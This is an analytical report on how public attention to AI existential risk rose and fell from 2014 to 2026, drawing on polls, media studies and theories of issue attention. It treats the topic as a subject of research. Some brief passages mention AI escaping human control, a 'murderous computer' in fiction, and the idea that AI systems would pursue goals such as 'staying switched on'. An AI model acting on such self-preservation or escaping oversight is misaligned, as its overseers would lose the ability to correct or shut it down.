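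The researcher called this weak evidence and said the causal model was not accurate. The model assumes that nothing else affects attention to two topics at once, but a televised debate between Hinton and Bender would do that. The rise in other topics after the surge could mean that existential risk never competed with them for attention, or that it had stopped competing because people had lost interest in it. The researcher also disclosed leaning towards the side that worries about existential risk.

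The researcher's own check on the model raises another doubt. Interest in existential risk should strongly raise searches for people famous for warning about it. The estimated effects were positive for most of them, but the effect for Yudkowsky was only 0.1, even though his *Time* article was part of the surge. A method that barely detects this effect could easily miss a real distraction effect.

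### Testing the distraction claim on people

Experiments that randomly assign what people read avoid the problem of common causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about different risks.

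Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, which people in every group already worried about much more. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. She had also called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom" on X. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects to that phrase but points out that it makes the result more credible, since any bias she had would have favored the opposite result.

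The samples are large and participants were randomly assigned, so the result is hard to dismiss. But the experiments measured concern just after people had read a few headlines, and participants could say they were worried about everything without having to choose. The critics' claim is about scarcity, so a closer test would give people ten minutes and a choice of articles, or £100 to divide between charities.

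Trippenbach and colleagues studied the question from the campaigners' perspective, testing messages on 1,063 people. They concluded that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern about AI more than extinction does. This fits with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people are more concerned about present harms. If anything, it suggests that extinction has trouble competing with nearer harms for people's concern.

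Distraction could still happen in newsrooms, foundations and parliaments, where space and money really are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction by contrasting the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

The evidence from institutions in 2023 was mixed. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. But President Biden's executive order on AI, announced days earlier, addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $0.57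 million over five years in 2021. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, though, so the 2023 decision may predate the surge.

### Concern between the surges

Searches about existential risk fell back in 2023, but concern did not follow the same pattern. Tracking concern requires polls that repeat the same wording, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov, which asks how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. It first asked this on 3 April 2023, in the middle of the surge (YouGov, 2023), and again that November in a poll of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). Later polls that repeated the question include YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

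Other pollsters have repeated broader questions. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks the same about people's own daily lives, and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports answers to a monthly question about society. All figures are for the United States, and each row compares answers to a single question.

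| Question | Pollster | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% (April 2023), 43% (Nov 2023), 36% (Nov–Dec 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (March–April 2026) |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 52% (July–Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
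| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (Sept 2026) |
| AI's effects on society will be negative | YouGov | 34% (Dec 2024), 40% (March 2025), 47% (June 2025), 46% (March–April 2026) |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | Reuters/Ipsos | 36% (Aug 2026), 39% (Sept 2026) |
| Workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | Quinnipiac University Poll | 24% (May 2023), 21% (April 2025), 30% (March 2026) |
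| Workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI | YouGov | 35% (July 2023), 34% (Aug 2024), 35% (June 2025), 36% (March–April 2026) |

Concern about extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, a drop too large to be chance. It then rose by nine points, nearly all of it during a lull in attention. On 24 March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy asked why everyone had stopped talking about the end of the world. A week later, YouGov began a survey in which 45% of people were concerned about extinction, almost the same share as in April 2023.

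Pew's series, unlike YouGov's, has a figure from before the 2023 surge, so it can be used to measure how much concern the surge created. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was 50% in June 2025, so 86% of the increase (12 of 14 points) remained, and a year later all of it did. In Pew's figures, the 2023 increase therefore looks lasting.

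The warnings of 2023 may have had little to do with that change. Pew asked about AI in daily life, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the December poll began. Over the next eight months, millions of people tried it and saw it write their children's homework. There is no Pew figure from early March 2023, so it's impossible to say how much of the change came before the open letters.

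The later rise in concern about extinction may also reflect a more negative view of AI in general, since people who have come to dislike AI may well give gloomier answers to any question about it. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% to 47%, while concern about extinction rose from about 36% to 43%. By spring 2026, the figures were 46% and 45%.

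Worries about job losses and extinction seem to have grown together, rather than one displacing the other. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026 in Gallup's polls, and from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's. Concern about extinction rose slightly over roughly the same period. The trend in people's fears for their own jobs is less clear, since Quinnipiac found a nine-point rise between 2025 and 2026 and YouGov found almost no change. Quinnipiac asked whether a job might become obsolete, while YouGov also mentioned shorter hours and lower pay, so the two may have measured different worries.

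### What the answers mean

A steady 45% could still reflect weak opinions prompted by the question. YouGov checked for this in April 2023, after people complained that earlier questions in its first poll had primed respondents to fear AI. In a second poll of 1,000 people, it changed the question order, listed eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI couldn't end humanity. It again found 46% concerned, so the first result wasn't just due to the question order.

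Before the second poll named any causes, 43% of respondents were concerned about the human race ending. Once it named nine, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it and 46% about AI, which ranked fifth. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried about one cause of extinction should be at least as worried about extinction overall, but a named danger is easier to picture. Similarly, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found 41% concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, slightly fewer than for AI alone, though that gap could be chance.

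"Concerned" is also vague. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might be very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible, while someone who puts it at 30% might be "not very concerned" because they think nothing can be done. The series is therefore better evidence of changes in concern than of how likely people think extinction is.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. Asked directly about the likelihood, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but still left AI out of their top two.

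### Concern during the surge of September 2026

Attention to AI risk rose sharply in September 2026, but answers to questions that pollsters had asked before changed only slightly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults over the four days to 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was three points higher than in August, which could be chance, since the September figure alone had a margin of error of three points. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives, compared with 55% in March.

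Those questions are about AI in general. Concern about extinction may have risen more, but it is hard to tell from the overall figures. The 63% in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Quinnipiac's 73% are both well above YouGov's 45% from the spring, but the polls asked different questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

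The clearest change is that liberals have become more concerned than conservatives. According to YouGov, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, and slipped from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If liberals, moderates and conservatives each made up a third of the country, and moderates hadn't changed their minds, the national total would have risen by only six points, so a modest national trend can hide a very large change in one group. In mid-September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

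Data on the ideological split exist for only two dates, so nobody can tell from them whether liberals changed their minds in September or over the previous three years. The split is still evidence against the simplest version of expert-led diffusion, in which experts issue a warning and the public as a whole grows more worried. Conservatives could hear the same warnings, so either they trusted the messengers less or liberals were also responding to something else, such as the closeness between technology companies and a Republican government.

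An earlier period of heavy coverage in Britain had little effect on what people think of first about AI. During the week of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the news was full of threats to the human race. Yet YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that only 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival, while 50% thought of everyday matters like jobs. Both figures were essentially unchanged from the previous poll.

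Concern that holds steady or rises between surges of attention shows that people don't need constant headlines to stay worried, so a lull in attention is poor evidence that the public has been reassured. Five months before Coxon posted his resignation, nearly half of adults in the country told YouGov they were concerned about the outcome he described. He didn't have to persuade most of them of anything new to get their attention.

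## Why attention returns

Recurrence is a new surge of attention after a decline, as happened with AI risk in 2023 and again in 2026. Three theories from political science and law may explain why subjects return, but a few surges in a row can also have more ordinary explanations.

### Recurrence, growth and chance

Slow growth in attention can be mistaken for repeated surges, because a rising baseline tends to make each peak higher than the last. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study in which about 40% of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from the final year. But growth alone doesn't produce lulls. A sensible rule is to count a new surge only after attention has fallen most of the way back to the baseline. If attention peaks at 100 above the baseline, dips to 80 and climbs to 120, that is one surge with two peaks.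 By this rule, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement belong to a single surge in 2023.

Random events also bunch together. Suppose the three surges date from December 2014, April 2023 and September 2026, which makes the gaps between them 8.3 and 3.4 years. If surges came at random, at a constant average rate, the probability that no gap is shorter than a fraction c of the average gap would be:

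probability = (1 − c)^(n − 1)

Here n is the number of gaps. There have been two so far, and the shorter is 58% of the average. Random surges would be at least this evenly spaced 42% of the time. To claim a regular cycle, a researcher would need that figure to be below 5%. That would take seven surges in total if no gap were shorter than half the average, or five if none were shorter than three-quarters. At the average pace so far, the seventh surge would arrive around 2050.

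There is also no good evidence that the surges are coming closer together. The second of the two gaps between them is shorter than the first, but that would happen half the time by chance. Counting a much-discussed essay from April 2000 as an earlier surge gives gaps of 14.7, 8.3 and 3.4 years. Three random gaps would also each be shorter than the last one time in six.

"Cycle" can also mean a fixed order of stages, however long each one lasts. Each surge of attention is then a separate test of whether the stages occur in that order, so the history of AI risk already provides some evidence.

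### Warnings before 2014

Warnings about losing control of machines are much older than widespread public attention to them. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, published such a warning in *Science* in 1960. Programs had begun to learn to play draughts better than their programmers. Wiener argued that a machine that learned might act too fast for people to stop it, so they had better be sure it had the purpose they wanted. Arthur Samuel, who had written one such draughts program, published a refutation in the same journal a few months later.

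In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers still use both arguments, but at the time readers encountered them in a scientific journal and an academic book series. HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, must have reached far more people. Progress in AI then disappointed, and there was little reason to fear machines that barely worked. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025) describes the field's periods of disfavour, known as "AI winters".

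Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the April 2000 essay in *Wired* magazine. A conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had alarmed him, and he proposed that humanity give up some research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Joy had a large audience and an insider's standing, but AI was only part of his subject, and much of the debate that followed was about nanotechnology. Two plausible but unproven reasons why interest faded are that technology shares began to collapse that spring and that newspapers had terrorism to cover after September 2001.

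For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found over 2,000 in English-language news since 2005. About 200 were in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007, which is roughly one article a month across the national press. Many relevant articles don't use such an academic phrase, so the results are a better guide to who appeared in the coverage than to how much there was.

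In 2012 public attention to AI risk returned mainly through the astronomer Martin Rees and his colleagues, who set up a centre at Cambridge to study existential risks. Some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies.

### The surge of 2014–15

A Hollywood film helped start the first large surge of attention. In May 2014 Hawking and three other scientists used the release of *Transcendence*, a thriller about a superintelligent computer, to warn in *The Independent* that dismissing such machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how AI might escape human control, and Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" on Twitter. In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

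By then the three men had "the media buzzing", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. No product that the public could use had prompted this attention. The article's author, Luke Muehlhauser, had reason to welcome it, since he ran an institute devoted to AI risk. He also reported a survey in which leading AI scientists gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%.

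The surge had no clear end. The warnings continued, but they were no longer new to newspapers, and some of the effort went into funding and founding organisations. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, as Horváthová notes, and in December 2015 he and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion. English-language articles about existential risk from AI became more common from around 2017, in the middle of what otherwise looks like a lull. Nerlich suggests that advances in machine learning and growing ethical worries led to this increase.

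### News coverage after ChatGPT

New products, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a series of warnings, including the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the one-sentence statement, contributed to the surge of attention in spring 2023. Horváthová cites a count of British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 in which "impending danger" was the most common theme, with 248 headlines, or 37%.

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published on 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after it. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract says tenfold. The share of articles with at least one expression of danger, such as a warning or a mention of harm, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

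Multiplying these figures gives about 50 articles a month with some language of danger before the release and 377 after it. More than four-fifths of that increase would have happened even if the share of articles with such language had stayed at 37.7%, so readers saw more talk of danger mainly because there was more coverage of AI.

The share rose partly because articles mentioned AI more often, an average of 11.8 times after the release compared with 8.8 before, which gave a word like "risk" more chances to appear. But expressions of danger also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all the expressions the software labelled, and the share of warnings tripled. Two people then read 400 sentences containing language of danger. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the sentences from before the release and 64% of those from after it, and the other in 31% and 67.5%.

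Much of this was about fraud and other abuse of the new tools. Mentions of vague or very broad threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sentences. This category is the study's closest measure of talk about extinction. The study can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the open letters, because both fall in the later six months.

The articles end on 31 May 2023, a day after the extinction statement, so they can't show how the press received it. A CNN media newsletter complained that news organisations had treated the statement as "just another headline" and that some major ones had left it off their homepages, but this was an impression rather than a count. If that impression is right, the statement got a routine reception despite having the most distinguished signatories and the starkest message so far, perhaps because it was the third big warning in ten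 weeks.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs offered an explanation for such fading long before AI was a public issue. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to American domestic problems usually passes through five stages:

1. **Pre-problem:** the problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm:** a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
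3. **Realising the cost:** people learn that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. **Gradual decline:** some people get discouraged, others avoid a threatening thought, and others are bored. A newer issue takes over.
5. **Post-problem:** the issue gets less attention, with "spasmodic recurrences of interest".

Attention tends to return in the last stage of the cycle because the organisations and programmes founded during the excitement mostly survive, and the old problem can become linked to a new one that people care about. An issue that has been through the cycle therefore gets more attention on average than one the public has never discovered.

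Wiener's and Good's warnings fit the pre-problem stage well. The alarm of 2014–15 and 2023 fits the second stage, and some of that stage's confidence appeared too, since governments began to talk about regulation within months. The third stage is much harder to find. Slowing AI down would cost companies money and leave users with worse tools, but there is little sign that the public had weighed those drawbacks before searches fell back in 2023. The 22-word extinction statement gave the public no remedy to weigh because, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explains, the signatories didn't agree on one. Boredom and competition from other news are enough to explain the decline.

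Donella Meadows, an environmental writer, gave journalists a larger role. In her account, they discover a danger, exaggerate it, look for doubters once everyone is frightened, and then drop the subject until they can discover it again. She had watched environmental coverage go through this cycle twice. Her account fits AI risk somewhat better because it doesn't need a third stage, but it is a columnist's observation.

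Downs based his theory on his own impressions as well. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before it, as Downs would expect. That average excludes housing, which peaked in the 1940s and, according to the paper's table, was about as busy afterwards as before. Natural resources came closest to recurrence, with 26% of its activity in the 1930s, 8% in the 1950s and 29% in the 1970s. However, these figures measure government reorganisation, which can happen without public attention.

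Organisations that came out of the 2014–15 surge helped to produce the next one. OpenAI built ChatGPT, and the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter. This is a stronger link between surges than any in Downs's theory.

### A technology that keeps changing

AI risk also differs from the problems Downs had in mind. He thought the cycle applied to problems with three features: most people don't suffer from them, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they aren't exciting in themselves. AI risk has the first feature for now, because extinction would affect everyone but nobody has suffered from it yet. People are therefore reminded of it in daily life no more than they are of a problem that hurts only others. It also has the second, since many people benefit from AI. It lacks the third, because the end of the world is an exciting subject even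 if there is nothing to film.

The largest difference is that the problem itself has changed. Downs believed that surges of attention had little to do with changes in real conditions, which were often worse before the public noticed them. Smog changed little between 1969 and 1972, whereas AI in 2023 could write essays and computer programs that no system could have written in 2015, so there was new evidence for an old warning. Peters and Hogwood make a related distinction between cycles that political priorities start and cycles that follow events such as wars and energy crises. The second kind needn't fade in the way Downs describes. If AI keeps improving, new developments should keep drawing attention, and the public would have less time to get bored.

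But many advances in AI don't trigger a surge of attention. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and GPT-3 wrote passable prose in 2020, but neither set off fear about extinction on the scale of 2023. Companies also released a long series of stronger models during a lull between late 2023 and August 2026. After any surge, people can always find a recent advance that might have caused it. A fair test would list the major advances beforehand and count how many led to a surge. New technology may create opportunities for attention to return, but something else must determine which of them people take up.

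### Punctuated equilibrium

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a theory of why most triggers do nothing and a few do a great deal. They called it "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology for long stable periods with short bursts of change. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, they describe politics as alternating between two kinds of feedback.

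Negative feedback pushes back against any disturbance, as a thermostat does. Political scientists use the term "policy monopoly" for a small community of officials and specialists who handle a subject and share a view of what it is about. When an outsider raises an alarm, the community absorbs it with a report or a minor adjustment. Under positive feedback, each change makes the next more likely. Politicians talk about an issue because the public seems worried, the public worries more because politicians are talking about it, and new people and institutions get involved. Eventually new rules or agencies settle the matter, and negative feedback takes over again. Joly and Richter stress in *Punctuated equilibrium theory and foreign policy* that the same institutions cause both the calm and the outbursts, because they keep new issues out until the pressure is too great.

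Researchers test the theory by looking at the sizes of changes from one period to the next. If institutions passed on every disturbance in proportion, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve. If they resist and then give way, there should be a great many tiny changes and a few enormous ones. Kurtosis measures this:

kurtosis = average of (change − mean change)⁴ ÷ (average of (change − mean change)²)²

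Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 3 for a bell curve. Suppose monthly coverage of AI risk goes up or down by 1 point in 98 months out of 100, and by 20 points in the other two. If the ups and downs cancel out, the kurtosis is about 40. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, by True, Jones and Baumgartner, reports that institutional resistance accounts for most of this pattern of many small changes and a few very large ones in what governments produce. High kurtosis in coverage of AI risk would be weaker evidence of resistance, because rare and very large outside events would produce the same pattern without it.

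The theory fits what governments did. In 2014–15 some of the most famous people in science and business warned of human extinction, yet the official American list of AI risks in 2016 didn't mention the collapse of society. Governments still treated AI as a matter of innovation, jobs and fairness, which is what we would expect from negative feedback. In 2023 that view changed within months. The head of OpenAI asked Congress to regulate his own industry, Britain held its AI Safety Summit, and the British and American governments set up institutes for AI safety. Then it was mostly specialists who dealt with the subject again, and attention declined. In 2025 Britain changed "safety" to "security" in its institute's name, and the United States put "standards and innovation" in the name of its own. Peters and Hogwood found that changes like these, in which one body replaces another, were the most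 common kind after a peak in attention.

The theory explains public attention less well. People could search for "AI extinction" in 2015 without getting past any institution, so resistance inside government can't explain why few did. The theory also gives no way to predict which event will end a quiet period, and almost any history of quiet years and sudden bursts fits it afterwards.

### Availability cascades

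People judge a danger to be more likely when they can easily think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this habit can reinforce itself. A striking event gets people talking, which makes the danger easier to imagine, so more people come to believe in it and talk about it too.

Two processes drive the chain. In an informational cascade, people who know little rely on what others seem to believe. Kuran and Sunstein imagine that Ames says a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but trusts Ames. Cotton would otherwise have dismissed the idea, but takes it seriously because two people believe it. Douglas and Entin then accept it because everyone else does, so five people now agree based only on whatever Ames knew. In a reputational cascade, people go along with a view in public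 to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think.

A simplified version of a model by the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, whose work Kuran and Sunstein draw on, shows how badly this can go. People decide one after another whether a danger is real. Each has some private evidence that is right with probability p, and each can see what the others decided. As soon as one answer is two votes ahead, everyone who follows does best to ignore their own evidence and join in. The probability that the crowd settles on the wrong answer is:

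(1 − p)² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

If each person's own evidence is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), a crowd that follows earlier choices ends up wrong 31% of the time. A majority vote among 101 people who each relied on their own evidence would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The formula is the same whether the danger is real or imaginary, and a cascade can spread a true warning, a false warning, or false reassurance. The size of a surge is therefore poor evidence about the danger.

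Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs", and they don't mean it purely as an insult. Many of these people believe what they say, and sometimes they do a public service by making it safe to mention a real problem. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* fits this description closely. According to its introduction, voicing concern about the most severe risks can be difficult, and the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. A young researcher who had kept quiet for fear of looking like a crank could now point to Hinton and Bengio.

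The surge of 2014–15 also looks like a cascade, at least among prominent people. Few of them had studied AI, and their warnings appeared close together and drew on the same few sources. The pattern fits 2023 only partly. A full cascade silences doubters as it grows, but critics such as Bender kept attacking the warnings in public, and if CNN was right, newsrooms didn't join in with much enthusiasm. Hinton and Bengio also had far more evidence of their own than Ames's neighbours did, so their agreement counts for more.

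### What each theory predicts for the next lull

If attention falls again after the surge of September 2026, the theories lead to different expectations.

| Theory | During the lull | What brings the next surge | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | attention stays above its level of August 2026, and new organisations survive | a new event, or another issue that AI risk becomes attached to, such as jobs | attention falls all the way back |
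| Punctuated equilibrium | specialists handle the subject, and small incidents make little news | an event they can't absorb, or new institutions taking up the issue | attention rises and falls in proportion to events |
| Availability cascade | concern falls along with attention, as people hear fewer warnings | a vivid event that campaigners publicise | concern holds steady or rises while few people discuss the subject |

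Kuran and Sunstein expect beliefs formed through an availability cascade to be fragile. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction fell after spring 2023, which fits that prediction, but it then recovered while attention was still low, which fits less well. Cascades may explain how surges in attention grow better than they explain what people believe between surges.

Growing coverage of AI could keep the number of articles about extinction above its August 2026 level even if journalists had lost interest in the subject, which would seem to confirm Downs's prediction. The share of AI articles that mention extinction would be a fairer measure. Testing punctuated equilibrium requires a record of the incidents that made no news, and someone would have to start keeping it before the next surge.

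## The case that experts drive attention

The theories of why attention returns mostly don't specify who starts a surge. Expert-led diffusion is the idea that recognised experts start it. But most people who know that Hinton is worried about AI have probably never read or heard him explain why, so the idea also needs an explanation of how a few people's statements reach everyone else.

### How a warning could spread

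One account is the two-step flow. During the 1940 presidential campaign, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, repeatedly over several months. They had expected radio and newspapers to sway people directly, but conversations seemed to matter more. Ideas passed from the media to "opinion leaders", who followed the campaign closely, and from them to people who paid less attention. These leaders were more like the colleague or sister-in-law whom others asked about politics than experts or officials. For AI, the equivalent might be a programmer who reads an interview with Hinton and explains it at a family dinner. Even a warning that starts with experts depends on ordinary people to spread it, and this can look like grassroots activity.

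People also take cues from elites, a term political scientists use for politicians, prominent commentators and others with a ready audience. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025) summarises the work of the political scientist John Zaller, who argued in 1992 that the public relies on elites in government and the media instead of working through complicated issues alone. In Zaller's model, a message has to get past two hurdles:

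probability of changing someone's mind = probability that they receive the message × probability that they accept it once received

People who follow public affairs closely receive most messages but know enough to resist many of them. People who ignore the news would be easier to persuade, but messages rarely reach them. A message can therefore have the most effect on people in between. To use invented figures, suppose close followers have a 90% chance of receiving a message and a 10% chance of accepting it if they do. If those chances are 10% and 70% for people who ignore the news, and 50% and 40% for people in between, the message changes the minds of 9% of close followers, 7% of those who ignore the news and 20% of those in between.

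Cues work best when an issue is complex, people know little about it, and the message fits what they already believe. AI risk meets the first two conditions. The third is a problem for experts, because people often reject expert opinion when politicians they like challenge it. That would fit YouGov's polls, in which concern about extinction rose among liberals but not among conservatives.

The social amplification of risk framework, which Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988, describes how a warning changes as people pass it on. Scientists, reporters, campaigners and friends act as "stations" that strengthen or weaken it. The public's response then has further effects, such as new laws, lost sales or new institutions, which can draw more attention. According to *The social amplification of risk on Twitter*, which applies the framework to 25,600 tweets about a tree disease in Britain,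 early research tried to explain why experts and the public disagreed about dangers. For example, the public feared nuclear power more than most specialists did. AI risk is unusual because some of the leading specialists are raising the alarm. Social media also blur the framework's roles, because one person can read a warning, alter it and send it on within a minute.

If experts drive attention to AI risk, attention should rise after they make statements, the public should repeat their terms, and attention should rise even without an accident. The third condition matters because a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would alarm people whatever experts said. But all three could be true even if experts don't drive attention. A new product can prompt both groups to pay attention, with experts speaking first. A protester whose placard mentions "p(doom)" got the term from specialists, but someone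 else may have persuaded her to march.

### The turn of late 2014

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, used Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find when people began to associate AI with danger. The association became common after the fourth quarter of 2014, and the danger people had in mind was mostly existential. Interpreting the data with the social amplification framework, Neri and Cozman concluded that experts taking public positions, not actual disasters, had been the "real movers" of how people saw the risk.

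The dates of prominent warnings match the surge in attention. That October, Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* (2015), and Hawking's BBC interview followed in December. This surge is the best case for expert-led diffusion because there had been no accident and there was no product like ChatGPT for people to try.

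Something other than a disaster could still have affected both experts and Twitter users. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in January 2014, a film about a superintelligent computer had come out in the spring, and machine learning was improving fast. Hawking and Musk had also given warnings earlier that year, months before the turn that Neri and Cozman found. Perhaps the warnings had to accumulate, or a famous person's warning isn't enough on its own. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that showing how the perception spread would require a network analysis to reconstruct who passed it on to whom.

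Another objection is that the people who gave the warnings weren't experts on AI. Hawking studied black holes, and Musk ran companies that made cars and rockets. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, calls them "expanding experts" because they extended their authority from their own field to another. Galanos followed such statements in the press from 2014 to 2018 and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. If so, fame may have driven attention in 2014 more than knowledge of AI did.

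Warnings about AI can also appear in a policy document but have little effect on policy. In 2016 an American government report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, discussed machines that surpass people and escape their control, but concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy.

Galanos's distinction is harder to apply than it looks, because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing the arguments about its dangers. Of the 111 AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explains the idea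 at length. A physicist who had read the book in 2014 may have known the case for alarm better than many people who built AI, but would have been worse at judging whether it applied to real systems.

### Who gets into the newspapers

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, tested whether academics or politicians led the debate about AI in Sweden. They searched a newspaper archive for opinion pieces from January 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 of 318 that were really about it. Three researchers sorted these by whether the main argument concerned a concrete near-term risk, a hypothetical or existential long-term risk, or no risk.

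| Written by | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Academics and industry together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces and took part in 10 of the 11 on long-term risk. Politicians and non-governmental organisations wrote none of those 11. (Some of the paper's group totals differ slightly from the sums of these figures, but the total for long-term risk is right.) Bruinsma and colleagues see this as a change for Sweden, where political parties have traditionally shaped opinion. Earlier research found that Swedish voters in the 1980s and 1990s followed party representatives in their views on computers and robots.

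The result rests on very few people. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and no computer scientist wrote any. The other academic authors came mainly from economics, philosophy and neuroscience, so most resemble Galanos's expanding experts more than AI researchers. Computer scientists wrote mostly about short-term risks, and the number of those pieces also grew much more after ChatGPT's release.

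The three researchers divided the pieces among themselves, so the study doesn't measure how often two readers would have agreed, and the line between "short-term" and "long-term" isn't always obvious. One of the researchers had co-written two of the pieces, including one arguing that scare stories about AI hide the real problems, and a colleague coded those two.

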